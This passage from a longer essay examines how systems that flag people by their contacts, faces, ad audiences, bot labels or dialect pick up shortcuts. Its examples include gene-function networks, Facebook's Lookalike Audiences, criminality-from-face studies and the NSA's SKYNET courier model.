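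Relatives, journalists, lawyers and aid workers have links to suspects for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing. Some of these jobs involve contact with several suspects, which raises a person's score the most. Offenders may also deal mainly with honest people, which *PREF-Gate* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, lists as one reason why the labels of a person's contacts can mislead. These problems matter for any system that scores people by their contacts. Chicago's police did this with a model based on co-arrests, and Israel's military reportedly did it with its Lavender system.

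The lawyer's score also depends on which contacts the agency can see. If two of her 200 contacts are seeds, one round of averaging gives her 0.01. But if the agency has only the suspects' phone records, it sees only those two contacts and she scores 1. Data collected by starting from suspects can therefore make the people around them look far more suspicious than complete data would.

### The test from genetics

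The strongest test of the assumption comes from genetics, where researchers use a method they call guilt by association to guess what a gene does. If a gene's partners in a network help repair DNA, the gene probably does too. Two genes may be linked because their proteins bind to each other or because the genes tend to be active under the same conditions. The genes already known to have a function serve as seeds, and researchers usually test the method by hiding some seeds and checking whether it can identify them.

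Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, tested how well gene functions could be predicted without knowing which genes were linked to which. They ranked genes by number of links and used that one ranking to predict every function. For comparison, they ran GeneMANIA, a leading program that propagates labels through the network. The table shows average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Gene Ontology and KEGG are databases of gene functions.

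| Type of link | Source of known functions | GeneMANIA | Number of links alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | Gene Ontology | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Protein interactions | KEGG | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Genes active together | Gene Ontology | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Genes active together | KEGG | 0.63 | 0.56 |

In the first row, GeneMANIA improves on guessing by 0.20, and the number of links alone accounts for 0.13 of that. Gillis and Pavlidis attribute roughly half to two-thirds of performance to the number of links across the human datasets they examined.

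The researchers' explanation is that genes with many functions also tend to have many links, so a method that names these genes as candidates for everything will often be right. They also ranked genes by how many functions biologists had already recorded for them, giving more weight to functions with few recorded genes. This single list was better than GeneMANIA at picking out candidate genes for Alzheimer's disease (0.78 against 0.74), schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and autism, although it used no information specific to those diseases.

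One test of whether a result depended on the actual connections compared the real network with 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its number of links but had different partners. For one group of genes, the real network's AUC was 0.67, and fewer than one in 1,000 random networks did as well. For another, the AUC was 0.78, but about 3.5% of random networks matched it. The second result is therefore weaker evidence that the particular links matter, despite its higher AUC.

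The problem was also hard to correct. GeneMANIA already gives less weight to the links of well-connected genes, but its results still closely followed the number of links each gene had. The researchers warn that forcing every gene to have the same number of links would hide the bias and destroy any real information in that number.

In a second study, *“Guilt by Association” Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule* (2012), Gillis and Pavlidis found that what remained often depended on very few links. They built a network of just 23 links among 45 mouse genes, and it predicted functions as well as a real network with 4.5 million links. They had picked those links because the genes at each end shared the most known functions, so nobody could have found them without already knowing the functions. The result shows that a network can do well on such a test with very few links.

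Their experiment on yeast is more direct. They removed each of 72,481 real links in turn and measured the effect on predictions for 1,746 functions. On average, the single most important link for a function supplied 39% of the performance. Removing some links made predictions worse than chance, so those links counted for more than 100%. Capping each link at 100% lowers the average to 24%. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the other links were informative.

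Protein complexes, groups of proteins that physically work together, were an exception. Their genes are densely linked, as fake accounts in a ring are, and the method predicted membership in a complex far better than it predicted most other functions. But Gillis and Pavlidis point out that success within a complex is not evidence about genes that interact with it from outside. Similarly, a method may be excellent at identifying members of a tightly connected gang and still be uninformative about people who deal with the gang, such as the lawyer.

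### Later replies and the comparison with people

Other geneticists have defended the method. *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues, 2013) discusses a study in which Singh-Blom and colleagues ran the comparison. A general ranking of genes did poorly, though better than some of the methods they tested. Almost all of the top ten candidates for eight diseases appeared on the lists for at least two of them. Singh-Blom and colleagues saw no problem in this, since a gene can contribute to several diseases. Pavlidis and colleagues agree that such predictions may be correct, but say a biologist would still want to know whether a gene was listed because of its links to that disease or because it has links to everything. They add that researchers rarely run this comparison, although it is easy.

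The best evidence for the method comes from Lehtinen, Lees and colleagues (2015), in *Gene Function Prediction from Functional Association Networks*. They used yeast data from before 2010 to predict which genes would gain new functions in the database from 2010 onward. Across 760 functions, GeneMANIA had an average AUC of 0.80 and their own method 0.83. Ranking genes by their number of links scored 0.59, less than a third of GeneMANIA's improvement over guessing. So the links carried specific information about genes whose functions were not yet in the database.

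The same study found that both methods still worked better for well-connected genes. Scores were higher on the usual test with hidden seeds than on the test with new discoveries, and a function's scores on the two tests were only weakly correlated (0.26). New entries were also easier to predict if biologists had added them soon after the cutoff. Lehtinen and colleagues suggest that information may have been slow to reach the database, or that researchers had used the networks to decide which genes to study. Police can create the same effect by investigating suspects' contacts first, because the offenders they find will then have links to suspects.

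The percentages from genetics do not apply to people. Geneticists average over hundreds of functions, which favors a list of genes that have many functions. An agency usually looks for one kind of offender, so the number of contacts helps only if those offenders have unusually many or few. Organizers may have many, while careful couriers may have hardly any. On YouTube, most known spammers had fewer than 500 links, and Li and colleagues left out accounts with more. Biologists can also test a predicted function in the laboratory, whereas an agency may never learn whether someone it flags is an offender.

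Gillis and Pavlidis could not tell whether the highest-ranked genes really had more functions or had just been studied more. Contact data have a similar problem, because someone under surveillance will have more recorded contacts and is also more likely to end up on a seed list. The number of contacts therefore partly measures how likely a person is to be labeled.

### Money laundering and the number of contacts

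Banks can use these methods to detect money laundering, because launderers move money through chains of accounts. Zheng, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*, tested a system on 1.4 million simulated transactions from an IBM dataset. A neural network first scores the transactions. Personalized PageRank then starts from high-risk accounts to find groups around them. Finally, label propagation spreads suspicion through the network using the update rule given earlier, except that $Y$ contains the neural network's scores instead of confirmed cases.

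The last step, label propagation, made little difference. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.609 to 0.615. This measure summarizes precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The system missed 5.1% of illicit transactions instead of 5.9%, but its false alarm rate rose from 5.8% to 6.2%. Because illicit transactions made up less than 1% of the total, the change added more false alarms than detections.

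One of the paper's examples looks much like the lawyer's case. An account sent money to seven others as part of a laundering scheme. The system identified the central account but missed at least five of the recipients and wrongly flagged a normal account. The researchers attribute the missed accounts to data being split between banks. They also argue that the method helps investigators trace the chain of payments from a flagged account back to a known one. This is an advantage over a score alone, though a chain of payments would also lead to an innocent supplier.

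The study does not rule out that ranking accounts by number of contacts alone would have worked as well. Zheng and colleagues compare their detector with logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and other methods, and their PageRank with the ordinary version and two partial versions of their own. None of these ranks accounts only by number of contacts. In their mathematical result about when PageRank can find a laundering group, they rank accounts by score divided by number of links. In the procedure they describe for actual use, they instead divide every score by the highest score, which leaves the order unchanged. If the walk works as they describe it, well-connected accounts keep their advantage.

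A simple count of links might do badly here. *SALT-GNN* (2026) reports fraud rates by number of links in HI-Small, a simulated IBM dataset of the same kind. In its training data, the rate was 0.05% for one to four links, 0.12% for five to nine, 0.03% for ten to 19, 0.02% for 20 to 49 and 0.09% for 50 to 99, so ranking accounts from most links to fewest would not put the fraud at the top. But a model could still learn that five to nine links is suspicious, so a fair comparison would use a simple model that can learn any relationship between link count and fraud.

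It is also unclear how much the links add in such data. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) compared seven network methods with a model that used only a transaction's own details, such as its amount, currency and time. On a sample from HI-Small, no network method beat the simpler model, and all of them did poorly. On real Bitcoin transactions, the best network method outperformed it, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.68 against 0.59.

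Simulated data can make a network method look good by accident. IBM's simulator generates money laundering from scripts that specify who takes part and how the money moves, so the offenders are linked because the designers linked them. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (2025) used a network of 2,483 conference reviewers in which researchers had planted 22 colluders and linked 80% of the possible pairs among them. Each colluder therefore has about 17 links to the rest of the ring, while the average reviewer has 19 links in total. One of the benchmark's detectors ranks reviewers by their number of links, and an auditor could run the same comparison on a real system.

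*Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026) tested whether counts of each type of link were enough to find payroll fraud in its own simulated company records. The counts alone gave an AUC of 0.89, partly because the simulator had given each colluding employee an extra emergency contact. The researchers then redesigned the simulator and compared fraudulent cases with closely matched innocent ones. The counts now scored 0.49, no better than guessing, so a network model that does well on the matched cases must be using something other than these counts.

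## Experiments on which features models pick up

Researchers who choose the seeds know what the seeds have in common, so they can check whether the people a system selects share it. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences let them do this on a working commercial system, because any advertiser could upload a seed list. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski and colleagues used the tool to test whether a model can select people by gender or age without receiving either as an input.

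### Seed lists of known makeup

Under a 2019 settlement of a lawsuit over discriminatory housing ads, Facebook replaced Lookalike Audiences with Special Ad Audiences for housing, job and credit ads. The new version looked for people with similar online behavior but ignored age, gender, ZIP code, school, relationship status, and religious and political views. The researchers could therefore compare two versions of the tool.

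The seeds came from public voter records, which list each voter's gender and age. The researchers uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters and had each tool build an audience the size of 1% of the US population. They then targeted both audiences with the same ad for Google's search page, and Facebook reported the gender and age of the people who saw it.

When all the seeds were women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad with the ordinary tool and 91.2% with the restricted one. When all the seeds were men, men made up over 99% with the ordinary tool and over 95% with the restricted one. Viewers also resembled the seeds in age. Their average age was about 22 when the seeds were 18 to 24, and between 57 and 63 when the seeds were 65 or over.

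These figures also reflect how Facebook chooses who within an audience sees an ad. When half the seeds were men, about 70% of the people who saw the ordinary tool's ad were men. But a general tendency to show the ad to men cannot explain why a list of women produced an audience of women.

Facebook does not report race, so the researchers estimated it from how much each audience overlapped with lists of voters whose race was known. They used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to make seed lists of 10,000 Black or white voters and comparison lists of 900,000. Facebook tells advertisers roughly how many people an ad could reach. In one example, an audience's estimated reach fell from 397,000 to 360,000 when the researchers excluded everyone on the white comparison list. The audience therefore contained about 37,000 (46%) of the 81,000 people on that list whom Facebook could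 reach. The table shows the final estimates.

| Seeds | Tool | Share of Black list in audience | Share of white list in audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Ordinary | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Restricted | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Ordinary | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Restricted | 10.4% | 35.8% |

With Black seeds, voters on the Black list were 3.8 times as likely as those on the white list to be in the ordinary tool's audience, and 5.1 times as likely to be in the restricted tool's audience. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 separate seed lists for each race, the restricted tool was slightly less skewed than the ordinary one, but most of the skew remained. Political skew was weaker. With Democrats as seeds, the restricted audience contained 42% of the Democrats on a comparison list and 26% of the Republicans.

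The race estimate covers only people on the North Carolina lists. Most members of each audience probably lived in other states, and their race is unknown, so the researchers call the result suggestive for the audiences as a whole. The gender and age results don't have this limitation.

The restricted tool could reproduce these traits because other features correlate with them. Many features that each hint only weakly at a person's gender can together serve as a proxy for it.

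But these seeds were random voters who had little in common except the trait under study, so there was little else for the tool to find. Real seeds also share whatever put them on the list. To test something closer to that situation, the researchers generated every possible Facebook staff email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, more than 12 million in all, and about 11,000 of them matched accounts. They gave the restricted tool this list and, for comparison, a list of random phone numbers, then advertised jobs to the two resulting audiences. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad in the staff-based audience, against 54% in the other. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, against 15%. An employer using the tool to find people with its staff's skills would have reached people who were demographically similar to its staff, but the test couldn't show whether they also had those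 skills.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, later gave up the restricted tool. The US government sued in June 2022, alleging that Meta's housing ad system relied partly on legally protected characteristics. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta settled, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. Austin (2022) announced in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* that Meta would also drop the tool for job and credit ads. As of May 2026, Meta's developer guide *Special Ad Categories* lists Lookalike Audiences as unavailable for housing, job and financial ads, but advertisers can still use them for other products.

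Meta agreed to replace the old tool with a system that compares the age, gender and estimated race of the people who see a housing ad with those of everyone eligible to see it, and reduces the difference. Meta moved from restricting the model's inputs to measuring its output. The Justice Department said in 2023 that a court would oversee compliance through June 27, 2026. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person. The evaluators' alternative cut costs and reached more people in every group, which suggests that Meta could have avoided the trade-off.

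### Why training favors shortcuts

The voters in these experiments shared a trait because the researchers had arranged it. Shortcuts arise when the same thing happens by accident.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives an exact definition by splitting a model's input into a core feature and a spurious one, which is the shortcut. Once the core feature is known, the shortcut still helps to predict the target in training but no longer helps in actual use:

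$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{in training:}\quad & \Pr(\text{target}\mid \text{core},\text{shortcut}) \neq \Pr(\text{target}\mid \text{core})\\
\text{in use:}\quad & \Pr(\text{target}\mid \text{core},\text{shortcut}) = \Pr(\text{target}\mid \text{core})
\end{aligned}
$$

With a list of suspects, even next year's arrests may not reveal the difference, because police may still be searching the same town.

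A small calculation shows how training can favor a shortcut. Suppose a model adds up two weighted features. The core feature is +1 for couriers and −1 for everyone else. The other feature is +2 for people who live in a certain valley and −2 for everyone else. In the training data, all the couriers live in the valley and nobody else does.

The usual training method starts both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. Each adjustment is proportional to the size of the feature, so the valley's weight is always twice that of the core feature. If the core feature's weight has reached $t$, then

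$$\text{score} = t\cdot\text{core} + 2t\cdot\text{valley}$$

A courier from the valley scores $t + 4t = 5t$, and a non-courier from elsewhere scores $-5t$, so the model classifies everyone in the training data correctly. But an innocent valley resident scores $-t + 4t = 3t$, and a courier from another district scores $t - 4t = -3t$, so the model flags the resident and misses the courier.

Putting both features on the same scale would remove this imbalance, but then the innocent resident and the outside courier would both score 0. Adding a few couriers from outside the valley to the training data would help. The valley feature would then sometimes predict wrongly, and enough further training would shift the weight to the core feature.

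Neural networks can rely more on a shortcut than on the core feature, even when the core feature predicts the label better in the training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can pick it up (its "availability"). The researchers varied the two independently in artificial data and found that availability can outweigh predictive value. Their theory implies that this bias is inevitable in a network with one nonlinear layer, but not in a model that only adds up weighted features. They also found that standard image models relied on non-core features more than the features' predictive value justified.

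Recent work has concentrated on the order in which networks learn features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that a network's output responds to the shortcut much sooner than to the core feature, and proves this for the early stages of training in a simplified model. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a similar preference arises when the right answer depends on whether two facts match. Neither fact is informative alone, so the network has to learn the combination. Evidence of conduct often depends on such combinations. For example, buying chemicals is suspicious mainly when the buyer's job does not require them, whereas a shortcut such as home district is a single entry in a record.

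Ordinary accuracy tests, like the test with hidden seeds, miss shortcuts because their data comes from the same source as the training data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) treats good results on standard test sets as a typical property of shortcuts. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the researchers filtered restaurant reviews to keep only positive ones that mentioned the ambiance and negative ones that did not. A model trained on about 4,000 of these learned to call a review positive when "ambiance" appeared. A model that looked only for mentions of ambiance would have been right every time on other reviews filtered the same way, so the researchers needed a separate set of 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern to detect the shortcut.

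In a classic image recognition experiment about 15 years ago, Torralba and Efros trained standard classifiers to tell which research collection a photograph came from. The classifiers were often surprisingly accurate because each collection had its own recognizable style. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) recall this result in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, along with a later one about detecting family relationships from pairs of faces. In a widely used dataset, both faces in each related pair came from the same original photograph. A program that compared only the colors of the two images did better than several published methods.

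### The dispute over criminal faces

The same problem is central to a dispute about whether a person's face can show that they are a criminal. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, trained four kinds of classifier on photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they counted as criminals. The best, a neural network, classified 89.5% correctly. The researchers had expected such models to fail, but they took the result as evidence that a machine can infer criminality from a face.

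Chinese police had published 330 of the criminals' photographs in wanted notices, and a city police department supplied the rest. A program collected the 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the internet. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a photograph's source therefore predicted its label perfectly. Any consistent difference between police and website photographs would let a network score well without learning anything about criminals' faces.

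Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a 2017 university course on misleading uses of data, suggests that the non-criminals were smiling in their photographs and the criminals were not. Wu and Zhang had reported that the criminals had a more curved upper lip, a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, and a shorter distance between the eyes. Smiling straightens the upper lip and widens the mouth, and people generally look pleasant in pictures meant for a company website. Smiling would explain the first two measurements but not the distance between the eyes. The case study also relied on only six of the original photographs and some composite faces.

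They also object to using conviction as the label. Research on mostly American trials has found that juries convict unattractive defendants more often, so a model trained on convicted people may learn what makes someone look guilty to a court. Better photographs would not solve this, because the seed list itself is biased.

In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov place the study in the history of physiognomy, the discredited belief that a face reveals character, and argue that such models are deeply flawed. Wu and Zhang had used Todorov's own research to make their idea plausible, but that research predicts what impression a face will make on people. Bowyer and colleagues stress that people can agree that a man looks untrustworthy and all be wrong.

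Wu and Zhang's *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* answers several of these points:

- **Expression.** The researchers had controlled for obvious smiles but not for subtler expressions. Their Chinese colleagues did not see smiles in the non-criminals' composite faces, only a more relaxed look.
- **Chance patterns.** They had also relabeled the photographs at random, and the classifiers could not learn the random labels. They concluded that the original result was not due to overfitting, which means learning accidental details of a small sample.
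- **Image quality.** They had cropped out clothing and taken steps to keep the models from using differences in cameras or file compression.
- **Practical use.** They opposed any use of the method in practice. With a detection rate of 89%, a false alarm rate of 7% and a base rate of 0.36%, they calculated that a man whom the model flagged would have only a 4.4% chance of being a criminal.

The reply does not remove the main objection. Random labels have no connection to the source of a photograph, so the classifiers would fail that test whether they had originally learned faces or sources. A relaxed expression would be as much a shortcut as a smile. The researchers confirm that the criminals' pictures were government-issued portraits, while organizations such as law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. They concede that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight",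 and expect that accuracy would fall if they could control for social class. The critics have not proved which cue the network used, but the study's design can't rule out that it used only cues such as expression and photo source.

Bowyer and colleagues show that high accuracy means little when each class of pictures comes from a different source. They trained a simple classifier to tell 1,721 mugshots from 1,721 photographs in a public collection of faces, and it was 95.9% accurate on pictures not used in training. When they gave it 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a criminal record, it labeled 63% of them criminal. They were criticizing a 2020 study by Hashemi and Hall that had reported 97% accuracy. In that study, every criminal's picture was a printed mugshot digitized with one model of camera, while the others were photographs of live people.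 One of its authors later told Bowyer and colleagues that the pair had agreed to retract it.

A convincing study would need pictures of both groups from the same source. Bowyer and colleagues suggest using identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people from the same group photograph. They also propose that journals reject any study in which the images for each label come from a different source. Few seed lists would meet that standard, because an agency typically knows its suspects from investigations and everyone else from routine records. A model may therefore learn to recognize people whom investigators have already examined.

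*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes many recent papers on inferring traits from appearance or voice, and a growing number of companies that sell such predictions.

### One question that finds the bots

The effect of data collection is harder to notice in a table of records than in photographs. Research on Twitter bots, which are accounts run by software, is an example. It resembles the search for hidden offenders because researchers learn from accounts that somebody has already identified as bots, and they can seldom confirm which accounts really are bots.

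Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined 11 datasets that many bot detection tools depend on. They replaced complex models with chains of at most four yes-or-no questions. On one dataset, cresci-2017, asking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" classified 98% of accounts correctly. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had collected people who tweeted that word.

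For another dataset, twibot-2020, researchers started with well-known, verified users and followed their connections. They automatically labeled every verified account as human. Checking only whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best published model. In caverlee-2011, an account's creation date was an important clue. The researchers had collected active spam accounts over about eight months, and such accounts rarely last long, so nearly all of them were new.

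Simple rules might work well because bots are easy to recognize. If so, a model trained on some of the datasets should also work on another. Hays and colleagues tested this, and the last column of the table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of bots and humans classified correctly. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Accuracy of simple rule | Accuracy of best published model | Balanced accuracy after training on the other datasets |
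|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| twibot-2020 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The models in the last column could use only a few basic features, such as numbers of followers and tweets. This limit alone does not explain the failures, because the same models scored 0.71 to 0.83 on accounts from the datasets they were trained on. Results were much better for cresci-2017, but it shares accounts and a research group with some of the other datasets.

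Hays and colleagues separated the bots by kind, such as spammers and fake followers, and found that simple rules could still identify which dataset a bot came from. This suggests that the different kinds of bots in the datasets don't fully explain why models transfer poorly between them. Collecting more datasets in the same way would probably not help much, since each would add its own peculiarities.

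In rtbust-2019, the dataset's creators had picked out bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets. The best model used timing while the simple rule could not, so some of its advantage over the rule may come from learning the criterion used to label the bots. An agency faces the same risk if it chooses seeds for their unusual travel and then finds that travel predicts who is a seed.

Most of these datasets also depend on people's judgments of who is a bot. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to suspect an account of being a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A model trained on such labels could learn to flag dissenting views.

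### Dialect as a cue in language models

A person's writing also contains cues to who they are. Researchers can separate those cues from meaning by expressing the same thought in African American English, which has its own consistent grammar, and in another dialect, then comparing a model's responses.

Early work found the problem in the training labels, which came from people who mistook a way of speaking for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues showed that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. When the researchers told human annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. Also in 2019, Davidson and colleagues found a similar racial bias with all five datasets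 they tested.

Large language models can also stay biased after developers remove the obvious signs, because proxies for the explicit trait remain, as they did in Facebook's restricted tool. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it. The gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.

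*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China rate texts in both dialects. All 19 gave lower ratings for professional tone, education and suitability for hiring when the text was in African American English, and 18 rated it more toxic. On the study's scale, the average gap was 0.77 for professional tone, 0.31 for suitability for hiring and 0.09 for toxicity. Sixteen models rated the writers of the African American English texts as less intelligent, and the difference was statistically significant in 11.

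This kind of comparison leaves open whether the models react to a writer's apparent race or to the dialect's low prestige. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) helps separate the two by including two varieties from Nigeria. Ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative housing-related adjectives than they did standard American English with the same meaning. For standard Nigerian English, which suggests the same nationality and race as Pidgin but has more prestige, the pattern reversed in some contexts. The models were therefore responding at least partly to prestige. This bias would still harm an applicant who writes in a low-prestige dialect, but an audit that varied only the writer's apparent race might miss it.

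How the task is phrased also affects bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that bias grew when models compared the two versions side by side. The experiments used Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, which are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. The finding is still relevant to flagging because a system that ranks people compares them with one another.

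An investigator could give a language model messages from a few known suspects and ask who else writes similarly. This task differs from those in the dialect studies, where the models rated texts or compared them in pairs without examples of suspects. If the examples all share a dialect, the request doesn't specify whether dialect should count. The matched-text method would also suit this task well. A researcher could rewrite the candidates' messages in another dialect without changing their meaning and see whether the model still picked the same people. Changing the content while keeping the dialect would show how much the model relied on what people had said.

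### From experiments to systems in use

The experiments show that models select people by traits nobody intended them to use, and that removing the trait from the inputs may change little. The effect appears in a commercial system with real users as well as in artificial data. But most of the researchers built in a shortcut or sought out datasets that seemed likely to contain one, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of deployed systems rely on shortcuts.

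The study of Twitter bots comes closest to measuring how often models rely on shortcuts, because Hays and colleagues chose datasets that are widely used in research. They had a published model to compare for nine of the 11 datasets, and in eight of those nine, simple rules came within ten percentage points of the model's accuracy. This suggests that shortcuts are common in bot detection, but it is weak evidence about a tax office, which may have audited some of its seeds at random, or about an intelligence service with a handful of seeds and no second dataset.

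Testing those systems directly would require the kind of access that Facebook gave its advertisers. Sapiezynski and colleagues could submit a seed list of their choice and see the makeup of the group Facebook returned, without seeing the model. Agencies rarely let outsiders submit a list or see the makeup of the results, but their own staff could run the same experiment with records they already hold.

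## Leaked documents and insider accounts from intelligence systems

Most of what the public knows about intelligence agencies' flagging systems comes from leaked slides and from insiders who talk to journalists. These sources can describe a system's design in more detail than any official publication. But someone chose which documents to copy or which officers to interview, and outsiders can rarely check these accounts against the system itself. The fullest accounts concern an NSA search for couriers in Pakistan, an Israeli system for marking suspected militants in Gaza, and a police platform in China's Xinjiang region.

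### Seven phones and 55 million others

The Intercept published two slide decks about SKYNET, the program behind the courier search. According to one, SKYNET was a research effort involving several parts of the NSA, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners. The program used call records from Pakistan's major phone companies. The other deck, from June 2012, describes how the analysts built and tested a learned model.

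The analysts' seed list had seven entries, each pairing a phone number with a SIM card identifier. The agency attributed them to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, though the seven entries may represent fewer than seven people. The analysts computed 80 features for each phone. According to slides quoted by The Intercept (2015), these measured "pattern of life, social network, and travel behavior". So whom a person called could affect the score, even though the analysts did not trace calls outward from the couriers.

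They first averaged the couriers' features and ranked other phones by how close they came to that average. To test this method, they left out one pair at a time, computed the average from the other six, and checked how the missing pair scored against random Pakistani phones. They assumed that the random phones belonged to innocent people, which introduces little error when couriers are so rare.

In early tests, the analysts could set a threshold that missed between 10% and 20% of couriers and wrongly flagged between 10% and 20% of other phones. Performance became "much worse" when they compared the couriers only with phones that had been in Pakistan, had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence partners. Some of the early success probably came from distinguishing local phones from foreign ones.

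They then switched to a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, and scores a phone by how many trees classify it as a courier's. A random forest can concentrate on the few features that set couriers apart, whereas distance from an average also counts features on which couriers differ from one another. The table gives the results The Intercept published. The third column multiplies the false alarm rate by 55 million, and the last two columns count phones the agency already had under surveillance.

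| Method | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | False alarms in 55 million phones | Already under surveillance in top 500 | Already under surveillance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the couriers' average | 20% | 11 million | – | – |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers and extra seeds | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 | 6 |

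The random forest was a large improvement, but even a false-positive rate of 0.008% produces many mistaken flags. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, the best model would flag 500 of them along with 4,400 other phones, so about nine flags in ten would be mistaken. With 100 couriers, about 99 in 100 flags would be mistaken. The analysts did not propose to act on so many phones, and looked mainly at the 500 highest scores.

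Both rates are uncertain. The analysts measured false alarms on 100,000 phones, so 0.008% means eight phones. Given sampling error alone, the full search could plausibly produce anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms. The estimate of missed couriers is much less certain. If the threshold caught four of the seven pairs, it could catch anywhere from 18% to 90% of all couriers, and even that range assumes the seven were a random sample.

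Adding the extra seeds worsened another measure. The analysts averaged one divided by each hidden courier's rank, so a courier ranked first counted as 1 and one ranked tenth as 0.1. This average fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. The deck's closing slide lists the 0.008% false alarm rate and the 1/10 average together, although they come from different models.

### Patrick Ball's criticism

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the test in Ars Technica's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016). He pointed out that the model had very few known terrorists to learn from. If the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training, he said, its accuracy estimate was "ridiculously optimistic".

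The analysts addressed part of this objection by leaving each courier out of the training data before testing whether the classifier could find it. But the slides don't make clear whether the ordinary phones used to count false alarms were also training examples. If they were, the false alarm rates are far too low, because a random forest can nearly memorize its training data.

Testing the model on one held-out courier at a time is also less informative if all seven belonged to the same network. The model could then identify the held-out courier by resemblance to an associate and still do badly on couriers from other networks.

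### Extra seeds with "interesting" travel

The fall from 0.18% to 0.008% came from adding seeds. The analysts searched Anchory, an NSA database of intelligence reports, for those with a particular unit's code and the word "courier". They took the mobile numbers from those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns.

A phone number in a report about a courier may belong to the courier, or to a brother, a landlord or someone the courier called, so the search could have put innocent people on the seed list. The travel filter also excluded any courier who worked within one town, however good the evidence against him, so such couriers had almost no chance of being labeled. A model trained on the people who passed will learn that couriers travel in the ways the filter selects for, whether or not most of them do.

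How far this inflated the test result depends on which couriers the analysts hid, and the slides do not specify that. If they hid only the original seven, the lower false alarm rate is evidence that the extra seeds made phones like those seven easier to find. If they also hid some of the new ones, the rate partly reflects how well the model reproduced the analysts' own filter.

The same criterion appears in the findings. According to one slide, the search had discovered "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns", meaning phones that nobody was yet watching. A model trained on people with interesting travel would return such phones even if none belonged to a courier.

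### Agreement with existing surveillance

The analysts had no independent list of couriers, so they counted how many of the top-ranked phones the agency had already "tasked", or selected for surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500, compared with 0.64 expected by chance, and six in the top 100, compared with 0.13. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

The ranking was probably not random, since it found 33 times as many matches as chance would produce, but this is poor evidence that it had found couriers. Analysts choose whom to watch partly because of travel and contacts, and the model scored people on the same things. Among the phones that matched, The Intercept found some belonging to people described as members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also others belonging to officers of Pakistan's own intelligence service and to someone identified only as a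 "Sikh Extremist". A model that had learned to find people of interest to the NSA would pass this test even if it could not distinguish couriers from spies.

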